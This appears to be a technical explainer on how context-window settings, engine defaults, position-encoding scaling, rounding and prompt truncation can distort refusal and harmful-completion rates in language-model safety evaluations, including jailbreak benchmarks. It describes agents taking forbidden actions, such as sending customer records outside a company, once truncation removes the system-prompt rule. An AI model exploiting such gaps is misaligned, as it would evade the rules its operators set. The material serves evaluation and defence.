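# Context-length sweeps in language-model safety evaluation

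## What is the context window setting, and what is a sweep over it?

A large language model produces text by continuing a sequence of tokens. The context window is the maximum length of that sequence, set by the software that runs the model. Many safety evaluators use short prompts and a single window size to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it carries them out. A context-length sweep repeats the test at several lengths to find out whether the result depends on length. "Context length" can mean several different numbers, and changing one often changes another.

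### From a conversation to a sequence of tokens

A token is a piece of text with its own entry in the model's vocabulary, often a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 words of English, so 4,096 tokens hold roughly 3,000 words. The ratio differs in other languages, and a capital letter or a leading space can change how a word splits into tokens. An evaluator who needs exact lengths has to count with the model's own tokenizer.

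A chat model receives a whole conversation as one such sequence. The model comes with a chat template, which joins the system prompt (standing instructions on how the model should act), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and marks the boundaries between them, often with special control tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models that use different markers although both are built on Mistral-7B, and warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message.

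The template also writes each tool's name, arguments and description into the same sequence. A tool is a function, such as a web search, that the model can request but not run itself. Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains that the developer's program has to run the function and append both the request and its result to the chat history. The prompt of an agent (a model working in a loop with tools) therefore grows at every step, even when the user typed a single line.

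The model processes the prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time. Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache* illustrates this with the prompt "Time flies". The model processes both prompt tokens and scores every candidate for the next one. If the software picks "fast", it adds that token to the sequence, and the model scores candidates for the token after it. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a limit.

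Attention is the operation through which each token draws on the tokens before it. In every attention layer the newest token has a query vector q, and each token i up to and including the newest has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. Hugging Face's *Caching* gives the formula in matrix form; for a single new token it comes to

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

and d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to one, so every extra token takes some share of them, however small. The sums stop at the newest token, which means that text placed after a request cannot alter the vectors the model has already computed for the request, while text placed before it can. The number of tokens in the sequence enters the formula as the number of terms. The window setting does not appear in it at all, though software can still let the setting in by other routes.

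The KV cache stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens for each layer. The model reads them at each step instead of recomputing them.

### Four lengths under one name

A developer might train a model for inputs of up to 131,072 tokens, while an evaluator runs it with a window of 4,096 tokens. If the evaluator's prompt is 3,000 tokens long, the answer can be at most 1,096 tokens.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
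|---|---|---|
| Trained context length | The longest input the developer trained or adapted the model to handle | 131,072 |
| Configured window | The maximum number of tokens, prompt plus answer, that the inference software allows for one request | 4,096 |
| Filled length | The number of tokens the model actually receives on a given trial | 3,000 |
| Output allowance | The number of tokens the model may generate before the software stops it | 1,096 |

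Someone who calls this "a 128K model" has given the trained context length only. The test used about three percent of it.

The filled length is usually larger than the text an evaluator typed. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the system prompt, every message, tool definitions, tool results, the model's output and its thinking (the intermediate reasoning some models write before they answer) toward the window. For some Claude models, Anthropic's service also inserts tags that state the token budget. OpenAI likewise counts input, output and reasoning tokens toward the window.

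The output allowance depends on two settings. If the evaluator caps the number of generated tokens, then

output allowance = min(cap, configured window − filled length).

If output is capped at 500 tokens, doubling the window to 8,192 tokens does not change how much the model in the example can generate. Without a cap, doubling the window raises the maximum output from 1,096 tokens to 5,192.

An experiment unrelated to safety shows how much this can matter. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the 1,319 test problems of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and changed only the cap on output tokens. Accuracy was 0.08% at 8 tokens, where the cap cut off every answer. It was 51.55% at 256 tokens, with 59.2% of answers still cut off, and 93.18% at 1,024. In a separate run with the model's thinking switched on, a cap of 256 left no room for an answer because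 the reasoning used all 256 tokens. An evaluator who puts a 3,840-token prompt into a 4,096-token window implicitly sets the same 256-token limit, and in a safety test the judge would then be grading incomplete answers.

### Who chooses the configured window

Evaluators often leave the context window unset. The inference engine (the software that runs the model) then sets a value, and the rules for choosing it differ between engines.

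Ollama is a popular program for running open models on one's own computer. According to its context-length guide, the default window depends on graphics card (GPU) memory and is 4k tokens below 24 GiB, 32k from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256k from 48 GiB upward. According to its FAQ, the default is 4,096 tokens regardless of memory. Neither page is dated, but the sample output for `ollama ps` includes a column for the allocated context in the guide and not in the FAQ, which suggests that the FAQ is older. If the guide is right, the same script run with default settings gets a window eight times as large on a 24 GiB card as on a 16 GiB card. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, so the smaller card's default is far too low for many agent tests. An evaluator can fix the window with the server variable `OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH` or the per-request option `num_ctx`, then check the allocated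 context with `ollama ps`.

The open-source engine llama.cpp has changed its default context window. An older manual from Debian, the Linux distribution, lists a default of 4,096 tokens. Debian's newer manual, *llama-server*, lists a default of 0, which means the length recorded in the model file. Another option, on by default, adjusts any unset arguments until the model fits in device memory, and it may reduce the window to as little as 4,096 tokens. According to llama.cpp's *fit-params*, this adjustment depends on the memory free at run time. A second program using the card's memory or a software upgrade could therefore shrink the window between two runs on the same machine.

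vLLM, an engine for serving models to many users, has a setting called `--max-model-len` that covers prompt and output together. By default vLLM derives the value from the model's configuration; with the value `auto` it takes the largest length that fits in GPU memory, up to the model's maximum. The notation hides a small trap, since vLLM interprets `1k` as 1,000 and `1K` as 1,024. The model's generation configuration can also impose a server-wide cap on output, which changes the output allowance while the window stays put.

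Docker Model Runner can use either llama.cpp or vLLM, and its default context window depends on which one it uses. Docker's *Configuration options* lists a default of 4,096 tokens under llama.cpp and the model's trained maximum under vLLM. The `docker model inspect` command prints the maximum that the model supports, regardless of what the user configured, so its output is not a reliable record of the window for a report.

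The provider of a hosted model sets its context window. Anthropic gives its recent large models a window of one million tokens and others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, 200,000. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, made up of a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. Customers can vary the length of their prompts and cap the output, but they cannot change the window itself, so an outside evaluator cannot test the effect of changing it.

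Readers of published results often can't tell what window was used either. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Among the papers that released no code, only about 36 percent named the engine, and without that name readers can't look up the default window. Pape and colleagues also found that changing only the engine, with the same weights, prompts and hardware, moved the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's refusals) by 8.9 percentage points. So if someone switches engines to get a larger window, a change in the results could come from the engine or the window.

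### Refusal rate and harmful completion rate

The refusal rate is the share of trials in which the model declines the request. The harmful completion rate is the share of harmful-task trials in which the model carries out the task. Both depend on how a judge, usually another language model, labels the output.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, counts an answer as a safety refusal only if it objects that the request is harmful, illegal, dangerous, unethical or disallowed. "I could not open the file" would not count. Turns that consist only of a tool call contain no written refusal but stay in the denominator, so they lower the refusal rate.

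A widely used test for agents is *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of harmful tasks that each take several tool calls. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes its scoring. One judge grades each run from 0 to 1 against a task-specific rubric, with partial credit. Another marks the task as refused if any of the assistant's messages contains a refusal, so a run can count as a refusal even though the model did part of the harmful work first. The average grade, called the harm score, is close to a harmful completion rate but not identical, because two half-finished tasks score the same as one finished task and one failure. To turn grades into a rate, the evaluator must choose a threshold. *Before Retrieval Begins*, for instance, treats 3 or more on a five-point scale as harmful and then recomputes its results with a threshold of 4.

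The two rates need not add up to 100 percent. In *AgentHarm*, Gemini 1.5 Pro under a jailbreak refused only 3.5% of tasks, but its harm score, the average share of available credit it received, was 56.1%. Some benchmarks add harmless tasks so that readers can tell a cautious model from a weak one. *SafeArena* (2025), which tests agents that browse the web, reports completion rates for both harmful and safe tasks and reports the refusal rate separately.

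### Setting sweeps and fill sweeps

A setting sweep keeps the prompt fixed and varies only the configured window. For the model in the example, the evaluator would send the same 3,000-token prompts at windows of 4,096, 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 tokens, and cap every output at 1,000 tokens so that larger windows don't allow longer responses. Operators can use the result to see whether changing the window setting alone affects a model's safety.

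A fill sweep keeps the configured window fixed and varies the filled length, usually by adding filler, which is text that lengthens the prompt without changing the task. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) ran one on *AgentHarm* tasks in *When Refusals Fail*, adding between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler before or after each task description. The filler was random tokens, passages of fiction, Wikipedia articles on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks. They tested four models through hosted services, so the providers set the windows. They list an input limit of 128K tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1 but also report its scores with 200K tokens of filler. It is unclear whether the model received all of that text, which shows why the filled length needs checking.

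Now suppose an evaluator raises both numbers together, from a 3,000-token prompt in a 4,096-token window to a 30,000-token prompt in a 32,768-token window, and the refusal rate falls from 80% to 60%. Write R(window; filled length) for the refusal rate. The change splits into two parts:

R(32,768; 30,000) − R(4,096; 3,000) = [R(32,768; 3,000) − R(4,096; 3,000)] + [R(32,768; 30,000) − R(32,768; 3,000)]

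The first bracket is the effect of changing the setting while the prompt stays the same, and the second is the effect of filling the window while its size stays the same. A fall of 20 points could be 0 and −20, −20 and 0, or even +10 and −30, and the evaluator cannot tell which from these two runs. If there was no cap on the answer, the output allowance also rose from 1,096 tokens to 2,768, which is a third possible cause of the fall.

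Running the short prompt in the large window, with the same cap in every run, shows whether a difference in results comes from the window setting or the prompt length. The opposite combination, a 30,000-token prompt in a 4,096-token window, can't serve as a control because the prompt doesn't fit, and the software would have to reject it or discard most of it.

People can easily make this mistake without planning to sweep the window. If a script saves GPU memory by setting the window just above the length of each prompt, the window setting and the prompt length both increase at every step, and the resulting graph looks exactly like one from a fill sweep.

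## Can the setting change answers when the prompt fits?

If the answer to the 3,000-token prompt from the earlier example is capped at 1,000 tokens, the prompt and answer fit in a window of either 4,096 or 131,072 tokens. Attention covers only the tokens that are present, so the roughly 127,000 unused places in the larger window should not matter. If nothing else changes, the model should give every candidate token the same probability at both settings, and the refusal rate should be the same at every window in a setting sweep.

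Changing the configured context window should not normally change answers when the prompt fits, but it can do so in two ways even if the prompt and hardware stay the same. Some engines use the window size to choose how to encode token positions, which changes the model's computation. An engine may also do the same computation in a different order, which changes the rounding. A larger window can also have indirect effects. It may force part of the model into main memory, lead the operator to store the KV cache at lower precision, or cause agent software that reads the window size to keep more history.

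### Position encoding and scaling

The attention formula on its own ignores word order, because a sum comes out the same however its terms are arranged. Many open models add order through rotary position embedding (RoPE). The model splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle that grows with the token's position. For pair j of a token at position m,

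angle = m·ωⱼ, where ωⱼ = b^(−2j/d)

Here d is the length of the vectors and b is a constant, often 10,000. The first pair (j = 0) turns by one radian per token, and later pairs turn more and more slowly. When a query at position m meets a key at position n, pair j contributes

|qⱼ| |kⱼ| cos(φⱼ + (m − n)ωⱼ)

to their dot product, where φⱼ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. Only the distance m − n matters, and the window setting is again absent.

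It can enter when someone runs the model on inputs longer than those in its original training. A model trained on 4,096 tokens has never met the angles that the slow pairs reach at position 16,000. Linear interpolation avoids them by dividing every position by a factor s:

angle = (m/s)·ωⱼ

With s = 4, position 16,000 gets the angle that position 4,000 had in training. The scaling also changes the angles in the short prompt. Its last token, at position 2,999, now gets the angle of position 749.75, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. In the fastest pair, the angle between neighbours shrinks from 57 degrees to 14, and its cosine rises from 0.54 to 0.97. A token four places back now has the rotation that the previous token used to have. A developer can train the model further until it handles this spacing well, but the model's computation on the 3,000-token prompt still differs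 from the unscaled computation.

YaRN, a later method, adjusts pairs according to their speed. In its usual configuration, pairs that complete more than 32 turns within the original length keep their speed, pairs that complete less than one turn slow down by the full factor s, and those in between slow down partly. With 128-number vectors and an original length of 4,096, the fastest pair makes about 650 turns and the slowest less than a tenth of one. Neighbouring words in a short prompt therefore keep most of the rotation the model was trained with. YaRN also multiplies both queries and keys by 0.1·ln(s) + 1, even for short prompts. At s = 4 this is 1.139, which makes every attention score about 30% larger before the model turns the scores into weights.

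In llama.cpp's 2024 change *llama : add phi3 128K model support*, the engine multiplies every position by a frequency scale before it computes the angle. This step doesn't depend on input length, so a 100-token prompt gets the same scaling as a 100,000-token one. The engine takes its default scale from the model file. In the discussion of YaRN support for llama.cpp, a contributor explained that the equations need the scale factor and the original context length, not the extended one.

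Scaling does not confound a sweep of the context-length setting as long as the scale factor stays constant. If an evaluator runs the 4,096-token window without scaling but uses a factor of 4 to reach 16,384 tokens, the model processes the same short prompt differently in each run, and a change in refusals could come from the scaling. Using the factor at both windows removes this difference, but the 4,096-token result then describes the scaled model.

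### LongRoPE: where the window selects the encoding

For one family of models, the window setting can change the encoding without anyone touching a scale factor. LongRoPE gives each pair its own divisor λⱼ:

angle = m·ωⱼ/λⱼ

The long-context versions of Phi-3, a family of small models from Microsoft, come with two lists of these divisors: short factors for inputs up to the original 4,096 tokens, and long factors for longer inputs. Inference engines, the programs that run the model, choose between the lists in different ways.

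vLLM's *phi3_long_rope_scaled_rope* compares the configured window with the original length. If the window is larger, the engine uses the long factors for every token, starting with the first, however short the prompt. It also logs a warning that this costs some performance on shorter sequences, and advises users who don't want that to keep the window at or below the original length.

According to a comment in the code, the engine chooses the factors once, based on the context window, because the KV cache holds keys that the model has already rotated. If a conversation started with short factors and switched to long ones at token 4,097, the cached keys would no longer match the new keys, and the engine would have to recompute them.

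llama.cpp follows nearly the same rule in its 2024 code. It divides the total context by the maximum number of sequences the server may process in parallel, and uses the long factors if the result exceeds the original length. A server with a total context of 16,384 tokens and four parallel sequences has 4,096 per sequence and uses the short factors. With two parallel sequences it has 8,192 per sequence and uses the long ones. An operator could thus change the model's computation by changing only the number of parallel users. Engines change quickly, so an evaluator with a newer release should confirm the rule in its source.

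Phi-3's own Python code chooses between short and long factors based on the number of tokens actually in use. In a Hugging Face thread titled *clarification on the usage of `short_factor` and `long_factor`?*, a Microsoft representative explained that generations shorter than 4,096 tokens use the short factors and all others use the long ones. *modeling rope utils*, which appears to be a copy of code from Hugging Face's transformers library, contains the same rule. J22 pointed out in *Continue the discussion* that if the first call contains 5,000 tokens, the long factors apply to the first 4,096 of them too. Modular's *LongRoPERotaryEmbedding* documents another design, which uses short factors for positions up to the original length and long factors only for positions beyond it.

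| Software | 3,000 tokens in a 4,096 window | 3,000 tokens in a 131,072 window | 5,000 tokens in a 131,072 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Short | Long | Long |
| llama.cpp, 2024 code, one sequence | Short | Long | Long |
| Phi-3's own code, as quoted by J22 | Short | Short | Long |
| Modular | Short | Short | Short up to 4,096, then long |

The first two rows are the clearest case of the setting alone changing what the model computes. The prompt is identical and fits easily in both, but the model rotates its queries and keys by different angles. With Phi-3's own code, a setting sweep would show no effect, but a fill sweep that crossed 4,096 tokens would change both the encoding and the length. Someone who compared results from that code with results from vLLM might conclude that the model behaves inconsistently.

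In vLLM, a Phi-3 model with an original length of 4,096 switches to the long factors when the window exceeds that length, so windows of 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 all use the same factors. A sweep of the setting should therefore show at most one step, between 4,096 and 8,192, and no change after that. A gradual decline across all the windows would need another explanation.

vLLM's warning about the switch concerns general performance rather than safety, and it gives no figure. A user in the Hugging Face thread also reports that the long factors do worse on inputs below 4,096 tokens, but gives no measurement. *LongRoPE2*, a later version of the method, trains the model on short documents with the original encoding and on long documents with the rescaled one, to preserve performance on short inputs. An engine that applies the rescaled encoding to a short prompt departs from that training setup.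 Most of the benefit of safety training could still carry over, since the weights are the same, but an evaluator would have to test this directly on refusals.

### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. BF16 can't store any number between 1.0 and 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a result that rounds back to 1.0, and so does then adding 0.0027. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same sum.

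A GPU splits long sums among many threads. The split can depend on the batch size, the number of GPUs, and the kernel, which is the routine that carries out an operation on the GPU. Different splits can produce different rounding errors. These errors are small and usually leave the most probable token in first place, but they can change which token is first when two candidates are close. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues show, the first run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the first continued with "know" and the second with "have".

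After such a flip, the two runs continue from different texts, so everything they generate later can differ. If the tie occurs at the start of an answer to a harmful request, one run may begin to refuse while the other begins to help.

Even when the model reads the same tokens, the window setting could change its answers if the engine used a different kernel, or split its sums differently, at a larger maximum length. On a busy server, the setting could also affect answers by changing how many requests fit in memory together, and so the batch size.

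Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of hardware and batch size by running four models in vLLM under twelve configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes long reasoning before it answers. On the mathematics test AIME'24, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. On the larger test MATH500, the same model's deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes no long reasoning, had a deviation below two points on both tests. Rounding is much more likely to change a token somewhere in a long chain of reasoning, and the answer comes only at the end of that chain.

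### What changing the engine does

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) made a broader comparison, running five models on five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and on Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. Their four main benchmarks covered mathematics, science, factual questions and code. They kept the weights, prompts, number format and GPU type fixed, used greedy decoding, and processed one request at a time. They also fixed the context window at 4,096 tokens for ordinary models, with output capped at 2,048, and at 34,816 for reasoning models, with output capped at 32,768. Both setups left 2,048 tokens for the prompt.

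The largest spread was 16.6 percentage points, between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K of 78.47% in transformers and 61.87% in Ollama. Scores for many other combinations barely changed. Qwen3 30B's, for example, stayed within 0.09 points on the same benchmark. The 8.9-point spread in jailbreak success mentioned earlier came from the same DeepSeek model on JailbreakBench. Llama 3.1 8B, the only other model tested on JailbreakBench, consistently resisted the attacks.

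To find the causes, Pape and colleagues switched off individual features on GSM8K and on the science benchmark GPQA. The biggest changes came from Ollama's defaults. Ollama added a beginning-of-sequence token even when told to use the prompt as given, and removing that token raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. These gains add up to 19 points, more than the gap to the reference, so the two problems probably overlap.

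Numerical differences changed scores much less. On GSM8K, disabling prefix caching (the reuse of stored keys and values when prompts begin with the same text) changed accuracy by at most about one point. On GPQA, it changed the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 3.54 points in Ollama and 0.51 in llama.cpp. GPQA has 198 questions, so 3.54 points is a net change of seven answers. Changing other numerical features also raised some scores and lowered others.

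A sweep that changes only the context window within one engine leaves any hidden token or repetition penalty the same, so most of the 16.6 points should not reappear, though rounding differences could. The cause of the 8.9-point spread on JailbreakBench is unclear because the feature-by-feature tests did not cover that benchmark. The spread therefore can't be taken as the effect of rounding on safety.

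Numerical effects can also be close to zero, but a near-zero effect on one model is weak evidence about another. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared vLLM with direct use of the transformers library on three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, the average difference was 0.001 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. For Qwen2.5 it was 0.025, with significant differences on 10 of 11 metrics. They attribute this to vLLM's own kernels, though they did not isolate them.

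### Changed text and changed outcomes

Switching one component inside a single engine is closer to what a new window setting might do. Verma ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on 256 GSM8K prompts with two attention backends, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, which compute the same operation with different kernels. With output capped at 512 tokens, the generated text differed between backends on 55.1% of prompts, compared with 0.86% between repeat runs on the same backend. With a shorter output cap, the text differed between backends on 39.1% of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.0% for Mistral-7B.

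Prefix caching had a similar effect on text, and for this feature Verma also checked whether the answers were still right. On five sets of 200 GSM8K questions, turning the cache on changed Qwen3-8B's text for 46.9% of questions but changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points. About 1.5% of questions went from right to wrong, and a similar number went from wrong to right. Most of the changed responses reached the same result in different words.

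A safety test could show the same pattern. The overall refusal rate might stay at 80% while a few prompts change from refusal to compliance and a few others change the other way. These changes hardly affect the average, but they matter to an evaluator who wants to know whether one particular dangerous request gets through, so the record should show which prompts changed as well as the overall rate.

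However, Verma's tests contained no harmful requests, and a refusal may be more or less stable than a mathematical answer. Many refusals open with stock phrases that have a high probability under the model, which should make a flip less likely. A small numerical change is most likely to matter for a request near the model's boundary between refusing and helping. This is an inference from how flips happen, and these experiments don't test it.

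All of these studies varied the engine, its options or the hardware. None ran the same safety prompts at several configured windows. Their results give a rough upper limit on the effect of rounding in a setting sweep. Rounding could change the text of the answers to perhaps half the prompts and shift the score by a few points, with larger shifts possible on small tests of reasoning models. The studies do not show that changing the window has any such effect. They also do not cover the switch in Phi-3's position encoding, which changes the calculation itself and could have a larger effect.

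### The fixed-prompt check

An evaluator can test whether the setting matters on a given system by running identical token sequences at several window sizes and comparing the outputs token by token, with repeat runs at one window size as the control.

The evaluator converts each prompt to tokens once, saves the token IDs, and sends those same IDs on every run. Sending text is riskier because the software may apply a template or add a token before the text reaches the model. Ollama's hidden token shows why it helps to log the tokens the model received. The runs should use greedy decoding, one request at a time, and an output cap small enough to fit in the smallest window. The engine version, GPU, cache precision and scale factor stay fixed.

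For a model with an original length of 4,096, good windows to test are 4,096, 8,192 and 131,072. The first two fall on either side of the point where the encoding may switch, and the third shows whether anything changes at much larger windows.

Changing the window usually means restarting the engine, so the control's repeat runs should include a restart too. Prefix caching can also distort the control, and Pape and colleagues found it on by default in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. If the evaluator sends the same prompts twice without a restart, the second pass may reuse stored keys and values that the first had to compute. The control runs would then differ for a reason unrelated to the window, which could hide a real effect. Turning the cache off avoids this problem.

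For each prompt, the evaluator records whether the outputs differ and the position of the first different token. At the rate Verma measured for repeat runs, about two of 200 prompts would differ by chance. If context lengths of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens give different text on 90 of them, the setting has changed the computation. If only two or three differ, there is no sign of an effect beyond ordinary variation. The right comparison is with how often repeat runs differ on the evaluator's own system. In the tests by Pape and colleagues, most engines returned the same score on all twelve repeats of GSM8K and GPQA, but vLLM's scores varied for some models. On the factual-question benchmark, scores varied between repeats on every engine.

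The probabilities of the first output token are a more sensitive measure, because no earlier flip has changed the text at that point. Pape and colleagues compared the top token's log-probability across engines and found that most engines typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01. A difference of 0.1 means the probability itself changes by about 10%. Rounding tends to produce small shifts, while a new position encoding can produce much larger ones.

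| Result of the check | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Identical tokens at every window | The setting has no effect on these prompts |
| Windows differ about as often as repeat runs | Ordinary run-to-run variation |
| One change between 4,096 and 8,192, with large shifts in first-token probability | A switch in position encoding |
| Changes at other windows, with small shifts in probability | Different rounding, perhaps from another kernel |

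When the outputs differ, the evaluator still has to judge both to see whether a refusal became a harmful answer. Outputs that match token for token don't need this comparison, and the refusal rate on those prompts must be the same at every window tested. If a published graph shows different rates for the same setup, the prompts, the output cap or the judge must have changed.

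## What happens when the conversation does not fit?

When a prompt is longer than the configured window, the inference engine or the agent software has to shorten it or return an error. Shortening can remove the system prompt, including any safety rules the evaluator wrote there. The refusal rate may then change with the window size because the same model received different text.

Software handles the overflow in five main ways. It can return an error, drop the oldest messages, cut tokens from the front of the prompt, delete part of the KV cache while the model is writing, or replace the history with a summary.

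### What vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama do

vLLM returns an error by default. vadimkantorov (2025) quotes one for a prompt of 42,861 tokens in a window of 32,768, and hyyuananran (2024) shows a similar message reaching the person who sent the request. Evaluators can have vLLM shorten prompts instead with `truncate_prompt_tokens`, which keeps only the last k tokens. According to the forum thread *Does vLLM support token truncation?*, no matching option keeps the first k, so the system prompt is normally the first thing to go. vadimkantorov set k to one less than the window so that long prompts would stop crashing the program. A prompt cut that way leaves room for an answer of exactly one token.

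llama.cpp also rejects an over-long prompt when a feature called context shift is off. Its own tests, copied in Debian's *test_ctx_shift.py*, check for an error saying that the request exceeds the available context size. If the prompt fits but the answer reaches the limit, the engine returns the partial answer with a `truncated` flag. ngxson (2025), in *server : do not return error when running out of context*, removed the error for that case, and later in the year ngxson gave the over-long prompt an error type of its own.

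With context shift on, llama.cpp frees space in the KV cache during generation. The code in *server : remove self-extend features* keeps the first `n_keep` tokens, deletes the oldest half of the rest, moves what remains to earlier positions, and writes a warning to the server log. In the newer manual from Debian, the number of tokens to keep defaults to 0, so the system prompt is deleted first. The model can then no longer attend to a rule in the system prompt, but the rule may keep some influence because the model computed the remaining keys and values while the rule was still present.

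Ollama can shorten a prompt twice. In the source code of an older release, a function starts with the newest message and adds older ones one at a time. After each addition, it counts the tokens, including tool definitions and any earlier system messages. Once the count exceeds the window, the function drops the remaining older messages but keeps the system messages. It reserves no space for the answer.

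According to a comment in the code, system messages always stay, but the list of system messages to keep includes only those before the message under test. If the conversation consists of one system message and one long user message, the message under test is the system message, so the list is empty and only the user message is kept. This two-message layout is very common in safety tests, so evaluators should check whether their release still behaves this way.

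If the result is still too long, a second cut removes individual tokens. In *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a user of the document-search program RAGFlow posted a log line with a limit of 4,096 tokens, a prompt of 4,339 tokens and a `keep` value of 4. This suggests that Ollama kept the first four tokens and removed the next 243, and the user reports losing the instruction. RAGFlow's limit was set to 8,192, but that setting had not reached Ollama.

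The two cuts are also logged differently, which is why people disagree about whether Ollama gives a warning. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of an online course, explains that Ollama logs the dropped messages only at debug level. The token cut produces a warning in the server log, which someone reading only the model's answers will not see.

| Software | What goes | System prompt | Warning |
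|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Nothing; the request fails | Not applicable | Error to the client |
| vLLM, `truncate_prompt_tokens` | Tokens at the front | Lost first | Not documented in the thread |
| llama.cpp, context shift off | Nothing; the request fails | Not applicable | Error to the client |
| llama.cpp, context shift on | Half the tokens after `n_keep`, during generation | Lost unless `n_keep` covers it | Server log |
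| Ollama, first cut | Oldest messages | Usually kept | Debug log |
| Ollama, second cut | Tokens near the front | Lost, if still there | Server log |

Other software shortens the conversation differently. According to *Build the Chat Prompt*, the agent library kani keeps the system prompt and any pinned messages, then as many recent messages as fit. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a mode in its hosted service that ranks the supplied documents by relevance and removes the least relevant first.

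### A worked example in a 4,096-token window

Suppose an evaluator tests an office agent with the following prompt:

- a system prompt of 150 tokens, with a rule against sending customer records outside the company (tokens 1 to 150)
- tool definitions of 350 tokens (151 to 500)
- a document of 3,900 tokens that contains customer records (501 to 4,400)
- a request of 100 tokens to email the records to an outside address (4,401 to 4,500)

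The total is 4,500 tokens, 404 more than the window holds. Keeping only the last 4,096 tokens removes the whole system prompt and 254 tokens of tool definitions, and still leaves no room for an answer. If the evaluator reserves 500 tokens for the answer, truncation removes 904 tokens, which include the system prompt, all the tool definitions and the first 404 tokens of the document.

Context shift applies when the prompt fits in the cache but the answer fills it. With a 3,400-token document, the prompt is 4,000 tokens long, and the model can write 96 more before the cache is full. If llama.cpp keeps only the opening token, it then deletes the next 2,047 tokens, including the rule and the tools, while the model is still answering.

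| Policy | Rule | Tools | Document | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No run | No run | No run | No run |
| Keep last 4,096 tokens | Lost | 96 of 350 | Kept | Kept |
| Keep last 3,596 tokens | Lost | Lost | 3,496 of 3,900 | Kept |
| Drop oldest messages, document in its own message | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Older Ollama code, document and request in one message | Lost | About 96 of 350 | Kept | Kept |
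| Context shift, 3,400-token document | Lost | Lost | 1,852 of 3,400 | Kept |
| Summary | Kept if the software resends the system prompt | Usually resent | Summarised | Depends on the software |

The same model could give different answers in these rows. Without the rule, it may send the records. Without the document, it has no records to send and may ask for them, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful completion. Without the tools, it may write the email as text instead of calling the function.

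If a share t of the trials loses the rule, the measured refusal rate is

R = (1 − t)·R_rule + t·R_no rule

Say the model refuses 80% of these requests with the rule and 40% without it. If half the prompts overflow and lose the rule at 4,096 tokens, and none do at 8,192, the measured refusal rates are 60% and 80%. In a setting sweep, the model would then appear 20 points safer because of the larger window. In a fill sweep, more prompts overflow as filler is added, so the refusal rate falls and it looks as if length had weakened the model's refusals.

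Models can take a forbidden action far more often when the rule against it is missing from the context. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine agent tasks in which a rule forbids the requested action. When the full context included the rule, no model broke it. Without any rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of trials.

### When the answer runs out of room

A prompt that fits can still leave too little room for the answer. The full results of Verma's output-cap test on GSM8K, described earlier, show where this hurts performance.

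| Output cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the rise occurs between 128 and 512 tokens. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of answers finished but 51.55% were correct, so in at least a tenth of all trials the model had reached the right number before its answer was cut off. Because some cut-off answers are correct, their share cannot be used to correct the score.

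An unfinished answer usually counts as wrong in mathematics, but it may count as safe in a safety test. Refusals tend to be short and come in the first sentence, while working instructions for something harmful can take hundreds of tokens. A cap of 64 tokens might leave the refusal rate almost unchanged but push the harmful completion rate close to zero, because the judge would see only an introduction. If an agent's answer is cut off inside a tool call, the software has no complete call to run. Verma measured only accuracy, so the size of this effect on safety scores is unknown.

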